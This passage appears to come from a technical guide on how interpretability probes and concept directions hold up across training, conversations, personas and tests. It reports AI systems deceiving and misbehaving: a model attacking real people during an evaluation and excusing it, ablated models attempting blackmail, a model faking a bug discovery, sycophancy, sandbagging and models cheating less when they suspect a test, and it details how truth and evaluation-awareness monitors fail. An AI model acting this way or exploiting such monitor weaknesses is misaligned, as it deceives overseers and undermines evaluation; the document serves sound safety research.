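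These counts help to show when the model began to connect its coding work with deception. They don't show when it learned the concept of a fake, which the original model presumably already had. The model's misbehaviour followed a similar course. After safety training, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on coding tasks it carried out as an agent. A developer who looked only at the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved, but the readouts gave a reason to keep looking.

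### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

Hollowell found emotion vectors in a base Gemma model, so emotion concepts also exist without post-training. To see how post-training changes them, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activity of one set of emotion vectors in both the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before each model's reply. The activity was fairly similar in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

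After post-training, the vectors for restrained or low moods, such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", were more active, while those for more outwardly expressive states, such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful", were less active. For example, when a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it from service, "brooding" rose strongly while "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell. The changes on challenging prompts correlated strongly with those on neutral prompts (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the activations in general, not just in response to distressing subjects.

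A shift in readings after post-training matters for a monitor even if the vectors still mean the same thing. Suppose an alarm goes off when the "gloomy" reading exceeds 2, and post-training raises every reading by 0.5. A conversation that used to score 1.7 now scores 2.2 and triggers the alarm, although nothing unusual has happened. The developer would have to set a new threshold using ordinary conversations with the new checkpoint.

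The experiment doesn't show whether the vectors kept their directions. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed they did, partly because the results fit this assumption and partly because earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5 had found stable representations. But if the "playful" vector had changed direction, its reading would have fallen even if the model represented playfulness as strongly as before. Calculating a new set of vectors from the base model and comparing the two sets would distinguish between these explanations.

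The researchers didn't compare the effects of steering in the two models either. They found that the models' preferences among activities were highly correlated, except that the post-trained model had a weaker preference for unsafe or misaligned tasks. This is compatible with the emotion vectors having the same effects before and after post-training, but it doesn't test whether they do.

### Reuse within one model, little overlap between models

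The stability of concepts within one model's training fits earlier findings about the model's components. According to Minder and colleagues' review, fine-tuning mostly reuses a network's existing capabilities. It changes how much existing components contribute and strengthens existing circuits, usually with larger changes in the upper layers. Minder and colleagues note that conclusive evidence for this general picture is still lacking.

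Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron first detected the letters "iy". This kind of reuse during training can make a finished model look odd. If fine-tuning also builds on earlier functions, a catalogue of the base model's neurons would be a sensible starting point for studying the assistant trained from it, though each entry would still need checking.

Few neurons recurred across the five GPT-2 models trained from scratch with different random seeds. That older study matched neurons by what activates them, so it might have missed neurons with similar effects on the output. Its result is still a reason not to assume that a catalogue made for one model will apply to another with the same design that was trained separately. The catalogue is much more likely to apply to a fine-tuned version of the original model.

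### Which classes depended on training

The studies answered the three questions unevenly:

| Class | Represented before post-training? | Kept its direction? | Kept its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits in OLMo-3 | Yes, though humour was weak | Turned during pretraining; change during post-training not measured | Early vectors still steered the assistant |
| "Evil" in Apertus | Yes | Turned during pretraining; change during post-training not measured | Almost none for vectors from before 13 trillion tokens |
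| Refusal | No working direction in one small OLMo model | Varied with the training method | Usually, but weaker after training that steered with the vector |
| Sympathy in the J-space | Yes, mainly during the reply | Not measured | Not compared |
| Emotion concepts | Yes | Assumed | Not compared |
| Chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B | Little trace on the texts used | Not applicable | Not applicable |

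The evidence for dependence on post-training is strongest for refusal, although the evidence that refusal was absent beforehand comes from one small model. Chat-specific latents may also depend on post-training, but a crosscoder can't show whether the underlying concepts are new. Emotions and most of the persona traits were present in base models, and training mainly changed their directions, how active they were, or when they appeared in a conversation.

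An auditor who receives a new checkpoint can therefore reasonably keep most of the old class names as hypotheses, but she should not rely on the old measurements. She should recalculate the directions, compare them with the old ones, and reset the thresholds. If she wants to use a class to explain or change behaviour, she should also repeat the steering or ablation tests, because the other checks don't show whether the new model still uses the direction.

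## Testing whether a class keeps its meaning across conversations and roles

A direction calculated for the right checkpoint can still change meaning while the model is in use, because activations depend on everything earlier in the conversation. The context-binding latents in Gemma 2 seemed to do this when they stood for different topics in different texts. Factuality is a more demanding test case, because the truth of a claim such as "sound doesn't travel through a vacuum" doesn't depend on the conversation. A direction that really separates true answers from false ones should do so at the end of a conversation as well as at the start.

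### Measuring factuality at each turn

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This made "yes" correct as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the answer word. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through space, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

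The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. The regression gives every answer a score φ, which is positive if the answer looks factual. To summarise a set of questions *Q*, they subtracted the score of the false answer *a*⁻ from that of the true answer *a*⁺ and added up the differences:

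$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Two invented questions show what a flip does to the margin:

| Question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can crystals cure infections? | No (true) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| | Yes (false) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Are chakras invisible on an X-ray? | Yes (true) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| | No (false) | −1.5 | 1.0 |

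Before the conversation, the differences are 3.5 and 2.5, so the margin is 6. Afterwards they are −2.5 and −1.5, and the margin is −4.

If a conversation shifted every score equally, the margin would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would need resetting, as in the "gloomy" alarm example. A large positive difference on one question can also hide a flipped question in the sum.

### Opposite day

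The first test used a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The user's announcement alone greatly weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

One explanation is that the regression had found a direction for "the answer the model should give", which is normally the true answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, so that the new direction had to score the true answer higher whether or not the user had asked for it.

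They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, even though they had fitted the direction to withstand opposite day.

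The model's accuracy on the same questions followed a similar pattern:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because someone could dispute the correct answers about a model's consciousness. An auditor who tested her probe on a few general facts halfway through that conversation would have concluded that it worked well, although its readings on chakras had reversed.

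### Stories, arguments and steering

The on-topic answers flipped in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, instead of replaying someone else's.

Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. The subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the flip.

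The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. This could mean that larger models adapt more, or that the small one makes less use of a long conversation. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the researchers to test it on the conversations.

The effect of steering can also change with the conversation. The researchers fitted a separate direction just before the answer and moved the activation along it to make "yes" more likely. This worked on chakra questions without a conversation, but after the chakra conversation the same intervention made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects with and without the conversation. A developer who tests a steering vector in one long conversation therefore can't assume that it will work in another.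 These experiments don't show whether the original factuality direction influences answers, because the researchers measured that direction only after the answer was in place.

### Belief, role or wrong label

A negative margin could mean that the model has changed its belief, that it is playing a character with different beliefs, or that the direction never represented factuality.

A lasting change of belief fits the evidence worst. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma process an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores switched back and forth with the speaker. In another test, they extended the chakra conversation with a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions moved most of the way back in one turn, though not above zero. The user had said that the model was being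 evaluated, which may have contributed. The researchers favour the role-playing explanation.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested it more directly with 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared statements that are false today but that the persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with statements that are false today and that the persona would also have rejected. A general tendency to rate falsehoods as true would raise the ratings of both kinds.

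With a persona in the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. Its truth-probe scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for falsehoods the persona would have believed (0.91 points) than for those it would have rejected (1.88 points). The falsehoods the persona would have believed still scored outside the range of true statements. Scores for simple timeless truths fell by 2.38 points, which would be enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable.

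Training could go further. For trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false statement, then challenged it and asked other questions whose answers depended on that statement.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
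| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training here taught the model a written description of the character's worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow harmful training, in this case on bad medical advice. The rows aren't fully comparable. The last row covers different falsehoods, and its largest shifts are on denials of historical atrocities. The layers also differ, and the figure for character training rises to 0.20 at the layer used for emergent misalignment. Still, learning to speak in character hardly changed the truth scores, while the other two kinds of training moved them part of the way.

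Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods the persona would believe from those it would reject. The probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). What the persona would believe and what is true can therefore be separate classes, at least in this model.

It is unclear why prompted personas only partly shifted the scores in Llama, while conversations reversed them in Gemma. The models and probes differed, and in the Gemma conversations the model had apparently spent several turns making the claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's turn, but scoring them in the assistant's turn gave similar results.

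### Truth or obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports the third explanation, that the direction has the wrong name. The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, which gave half of them as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first presented each answer under the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt.

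Another experiment tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The two answers were (13), which is correct but in the wrong format, and [11], which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scored every false answer above every true one.

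| Training data for the probe | Llama 3.3 70B, separate prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, same persona prompt | Gemma 3 27B, same persona prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
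| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first four probes look adequate in the first column, but in the last column each rated the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. This is expected on opposite day, when obeying means saying something false. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its perfect score for obedience is unsurprising, because they included orders to answer falsely in its training data for that purpose, but it also did well on personas that were not in that data.

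Gemma 3 27B is the model whose answers flipped in the conversations. Under a persona prompt, its activations still contained enough information to rank true answers above false ones in most cases. This is evidence against the view that a role simply overwrites what the model represents as true. The new probe's performance was uneven, though, with an AUROC of only 0.69 in Gemma on questions put to a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

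None of this explains why Lampinen and colleagues' direction failed even though they also trained it on inverted answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn exchanges, and they expect that properties other than obedience can also mislead a probe. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.17 with a shared persona prompt.

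Repetition may be one such property. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a correctness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged to the next turn. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, so an increase didn't show that an answer was right. On four other models, the pattern didn't hold for new questions.

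A direction labeled "factual" can reverse both because the model is playing a role and because the label is wrong. A role can change which answer the model treats as appropriate, and a direction that tracks appropriateness will then reverse. "Factual" would be the wrong name for that direction, even if the model represents factuality somewhere else.

### Broad and narrow truth directions

A direction that fails in a new context might be one of several truth directions, each covering a different range of cases. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. Nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and on falsehoods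 the user expects, as in a game of opposite day. The average AUROC on these two tests was about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the data worked well everywhere, so the failures don't show that there is no general direction.

Some of the failure may come from how researchers fit probes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that probes trained on the full residual stream also learn details of the task they were trained on. When restricted to a smaller space that lying and sycophancy share, the probes transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model.

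Ying and colleagues found a useful way to predict whether one probe will work on another's data. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension the same weight, including those in which the activations hardly vary. They weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data instead:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A, \mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}}$$

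The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes will rank most examples alike, because they differ only in the sign of their weight on the second axis, which varies less. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low cosine between two directions may therefore not be a good reason to split a class.

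A general direction is not necessarily the best one for changing behaviour. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The general direction may therefore be useful only for detection.

### Probes in persona coordinates

If roles cause much of the trouble, researchers might build probes from the differences between roles. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama 3.2-3B. Their method comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which describes a direction that corresponds to how strongly a model acts as its default assistant.

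For deception, the researchers prompted the model to act as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. Every character answered the same ten questions about disclosing awkward information. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They then subtracted the overall mean, as they had with the emotion vectors, and computed the first three principal components. The new probes took as input only each activation's projections onto these three components.

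To see why this can help, suppose a toy activation records concealment in its first entry and length in its second. In one dataset, lies are long, at (1, 2), and truths are short, at (0, 0). An ordinary probe could learn the direction (1, 2). In another dataset, lies are short, at (1, 0), and truths are long, at (0, 2), so this probe scores the lies 1 and the truths 4. If the personas differ only in concealment, a probe that uses the persona coordinate reads only the first entry and separates lies from truths in both datasets. But it can't use length, which helped the ordinary probe on the first dataset.

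Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, persona coordinates improved most transfers from one dataset to another, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. They often made results worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and they weakened some transfers that already worked well. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Ordinary probes worked well within each cluster but poorly between the two, and persona coordinates helped mainly with transfers between clusters. Mahadik and Skapars don't know whether the clusters reflect two kinds of sycophancy in the model or their choice of personas.

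The evidence is still limited. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, and the researchers tried several families of deceptive personas, so some of the gain may depend on which ones they kept. Some of the deception labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports label noise in the Harm Pressure setting, and one of the five datasets is called HarmPressureChoice. None of the tests followed a class through a long conversation, and the smallest Gemma, which is close to this Llama in size, had hardly flipped anyway.

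Fixed persona coordinates could also fail under a new persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes when researchers extract it under different personas, and that these changes accompany differences in how well steering and probes work. *The Assistant Axis* acknowledges that a single linear direction probably doesn't capture the whole assistant persona.

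### When to narrow, split or drop a class

An analyst needs test items with known answers, some on the conversation's topic and some unrelated to it. She should fix the direction, layer and threshold on short prompts, then measure the same items with these changes, one at a time:

- an unrelated conversation of the same length
- a conversation that argues for a false answer, measured at several turns
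- an instruction to answer falsely
- a persona, with the true and false answers under the same prompt
- the same claims in a story
- a different speaker making the claim
- a late correction

The unrelated conversation is the control, so an on-topic conversation's effect counts only if it is larger than the control's. The control is needed because contexts that shouldn't affect the truth of a sentence often change probe outputs anyway, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), relevant context usually changed truth directions more than random context did.

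For each context, the researcher should separately record how well the direction ranks true answers above false ones and the errors it makes at the fixed threshold. If she also plans to steer the model with the direction, she should repeat the steering at early and late turns.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All scores shift together, and the ranking holds | Keep the class and reset the threshold for that context |
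| The ranking fails only in contexts she can specify | Narrow the class to exclude them |
| The ranking fails, but a probe trained on all the contexts works on a new one | Keep the class and replace the direction |
| Two properties come apart, and each has a direction that works on new data | Split the class |
| Refitted directions still follow obedience, repetition or the prompt in new contexts | Drop the class under its present name |

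Suppose a "false statement" probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts, 0.95 after unrelated conversations, and 0.30 after a persuasive conversation when tested on statements about that conversation's topic. The analyst should try refitting the probe with persuasive conversations on some topics and testing it on others. If the AUROC on the held-out topics rises to 0.93, she can keep the class and use the new direction. If it stays at 0.30, she could narrow the class to "false statements about topics the conversation hasn't argued about". If unrelated conversations had also reduced the AUROC to about 0.5, and refitting hadn't helped, she should drop the class.

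A researcher who refits a direction needs to leave at least one kind of context out of the training data and test on it. Lampinen and colleagues included an opposite-day prompt when training their direction. The direction held up under that prompt but failed in the next kind of conversation they tried.

Narrowing a class makes its name more accurate but can make a monitor that relies on it less useful. In the chakra conversation, the narrower class excludes the statements a developer would most want to check, so someone would need another way to detect when they occur.

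## Representations of being tested

Safety researchers collect much of their evidence in tests, and a capable model may recognise a test. If it then behaves better than it would with real users, the results make it look safer than it is. Auditors therefore want to find representations of being tested. These representations can also distort other classes, because researchers often build classes such as "deception" from test transcripts.

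### Three states that look alike

Suppose a model playing an email assistant reads that an executive plans to replace it. If it writes in its reasoning that this is clearly a test, that is verbalized evaluation awareness. If it represents its situation as a test but doesn't write this down, the awareness is unverbalized. It might also represent only the emails as artificial, much as it would represent a short story as fiction, and draw no conclusion about its own situation.

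A model's recognition that material is artificial is easy to mistake for a belief that it is being tested, because words such as "fake" and "scenario" describe both. The two also tend to occur together, since most test prompts are artificial. But a model can also recognise artificial material during real use, for instance when a user pastes in an exam question or asks for comments on a novel. An auditor who confuses the two might distrust a model's good behaviour only because the model noticed that the names in an email sounded invented.

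A model's written statement that it is in a test does not prove that it believes this. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Some of its remarks about simulation may therefore have been excuses.

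A question such as "Does this look like a test?" suggests to the model that it might be one. Being asked also lets the model draw inferences from the whole transcript that it hadn't drawn while answering the original prompt. Researchers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in the model's activations.

### Probes in open models

The main early study is Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues' *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They used six sets of contrasting examples, fitting a probe at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B for each set. For each set, they kept the layer whose probe best separated test contexts from deployment contexts in an existing dataset. The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83.

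The researchers chose a probe for further work that was trained on "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether the model was being evaluated. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters, so neither cue explains the result by itself. The probe's figure is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same dataset to choose the layer.

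Subtler cues remain. The prompts the probe labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and those it labelled as deployment tended to be slightly shorter. It also wrongly labelled some real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four datasets for studying deception, it labelled as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of those in a dataset called AI Liar. They suggest the AI Liar figure is lower because its prompts are concise and resemble real situations.

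*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested whether probes detect formatting rather than evaluation awareness, by rewriting deployment prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout more than to style. A new probe trained on paired examples reduced the error to 7.2% and still recognised every casually worded test question. But neither probe labelled prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. Either the model doesn't recognise those prompts as tests, or the probes detect something narrower than evaluation awareness.

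Two other studies built on Nguyen and colleagues' materials and may have inherited the same cues. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used their synthetic prompts to fit probes to a range of models. A larger model could therefore look more aware of being tested only because it is better at recognising benchmark formats. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) had Claude write seven realistic versions of each test prompt, then used the original probe to select the most deployment-like one. If the probe responds partly to formatting, this procedure will favour plainly formatted versions whether or not the model represents them as more realistic.

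*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) presents a better-controlled probe, using 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair contain the same task and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This removes most formatting cues, but the test version may explicitly mention a benchmark, so the probe could still be detecting mentions of tests.

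There is also little evidence that Llama used the direction Nguyen and colleagues found. They instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with sparse autoencoder latents recovered up to 25%, but a latent for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, so some of that effect may have come from general disruption. The model was following an instruction to underperform, which it could do without representing whether it was being tested. The direction could therefore still matter when a model isn't told how to behave.

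### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Natural language autoencoders produce text descriptions of activations, which can in principle separate the three states better than a probe can because they can specify what is artificial. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions of its activations that included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which concerns the model's own situation.

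To measure this across many transcripts, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one of its descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. A separate grader looked for this awareness in the model's written output. The tests comprised seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, and the controls were internal coding sessions and real user traffic.

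The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% on ordinary claude.ai traffic. Verbalized awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test, where the descriptions showed less awareness than the text. The random tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a passage didn't show awareness.

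Because one flagged description is enough for a transcript to count as aware, the measure is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a hundred, independently of the others, about 39% of unaware transcripts would count as aware. An error rate of one in a thousand would give about 5%. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that sample is too small to establish such a low error rate. The controls are more informative, with only two of 50 coding sessions counted as aware. False alarms must therefore have been rare, although with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A score slightly above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of awareness.

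Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the model was representing tests as a topic, which can be confused with representing that it is being tested. Some descriptions that counted as awareness are also ambiguous. The grader accepted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" but not "Indian chemistry exam format". GPQA is a science benchmark for AI models, but a model could also recognise the style of a GPQA question that a real user had pasted in.

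Since nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved as expected when they changed conditions that should affect that belief:

- They steered the model along the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was undergoing testing and on a matched control. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
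- They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks show that the measure isn't arbitrary, but they don't fully separate awareness of being tested from recognition of artificial text. The realistic rewrites removed exam formatting as well as reasons to suspect a test, so a measure that tracked only exam formatting would also have fallen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

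### "Fake" and "fictional" in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues found similar signs with the Jacobian lens, which shows the words a model is poised to output. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails in a blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. To find out whether this affected the model's behaviour, they chose about 27 tokens that seemed to mark the scenario as artificial, including "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark", and ablated their directions in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the test, each 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it.

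After the ablation, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The intact model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, whereas the ablated model did in 13 (7%). In most of the remaining runs, the ablated model declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for the model's good behaviour. But an auditor who had seen only the intact model would have missed a tendency to blackmail.

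The ablation can't show which of the last two states mattered. It removed "fictional" along with "benchmark", so the model may have lost its sense that the emails were invented, its belief that someone was testing it, or both. The distinction might make little difference for predicting behaviour in deployment, because real emails would give the model no reason to think either. But it does matter if someone wants to use the same tokens to detect evaluation awareness in other conversations.

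Other examples from the same study show how such an alarm could go wrong. "Fake" was also prominent when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditing agent had fabricated, and when Opus 4.6 decided to insert a made-up bug into code and present it as a discovery. The word fits the whole situation in the blackmail test, a document in the search results case, and the model's own dishonesty in the coding session. A taxonomy that sorts readouts by word would put all three in the same class. "Fictional" is similarly ambiguous, since it appeared when the model played a character other than Claude.

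Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple score for evaluation awareness. They averaged the readout's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared the score with the autoencoder method at the start of the assistant's turns in audits of Opus 4.6. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. When they compared these with 594 unflagged positions, the score was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one 85% of the time.

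The score also passed versions of the earlier checks. It rose with steering towards testing on all six evaluations and fell with the realistic rewrites on all 11, significantly on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored above the internal coding sessions, but only ten scored above ordinary claude.ai conversations. The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the findings come from a quirk of one of them, but it is weaker evidence that either measures awareness specifically, because both could be responding to artificial text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "fictional" might be active in a real discussion of fiction, and suggest using a language model to filter out such cases.

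### How often recent models suspect a test

Models now recognize tests often enough to affect most alignment findings. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It may have been convinced of this in fewer cases.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something different, the share of audit transcripts in which internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with a score of 6 or more indicating such a link. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic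 doesn't report whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but it suggests that a test that worked on one version of a model can mislead on the next.

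The rate also depends on who designs the test. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested in Anthropic's 16 evaluations, but the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw high levels of verbalized awareness in early checkpoints of the model. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

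### Separating a class from the test

A researcher looking for a deception direction might take deceptive transcripts from tests, where they are easiest to produce, and honest ones from ordinary traffic. The resulting direction may then partly track the model's recognition of the test. Nguyen and colleagues found a hint of this in two of their datasets, where the probe tended to score scripted conversations as more test-like when the assistant acted deceptively than when it was honest, though they say this needs more investigation.

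A crossed design deals with the problem by including examples of all four combinations of setting and behaviour. In the toy activations below, the first entry represents deception and the second recognition of a test.

| Setting | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Looks real | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The researcher's original data contain only the deceptive tests and the honest real conversations. Subtracting their averages gives the direction (1, 3). The deceptive tests score 10 along this direction and the honest real conversations score 0, so a threshold of 5 separates her data perfectly. But the honest tests score 9 and real deception scores 1, so her monitor would flag every test, honest or deceptive, and miss every case of real deception.

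With equal numbers of all four kinds, the deceptive average is (1, 1.5) and the honest average is (0, 1.5). The difference is (1, 0), which tracks only deception. But if 90% of the deceptive examples and only 10% of the honest ones came from tests, the difference would be (1, 2.4), which would still reflect recognition of the test more than deception.

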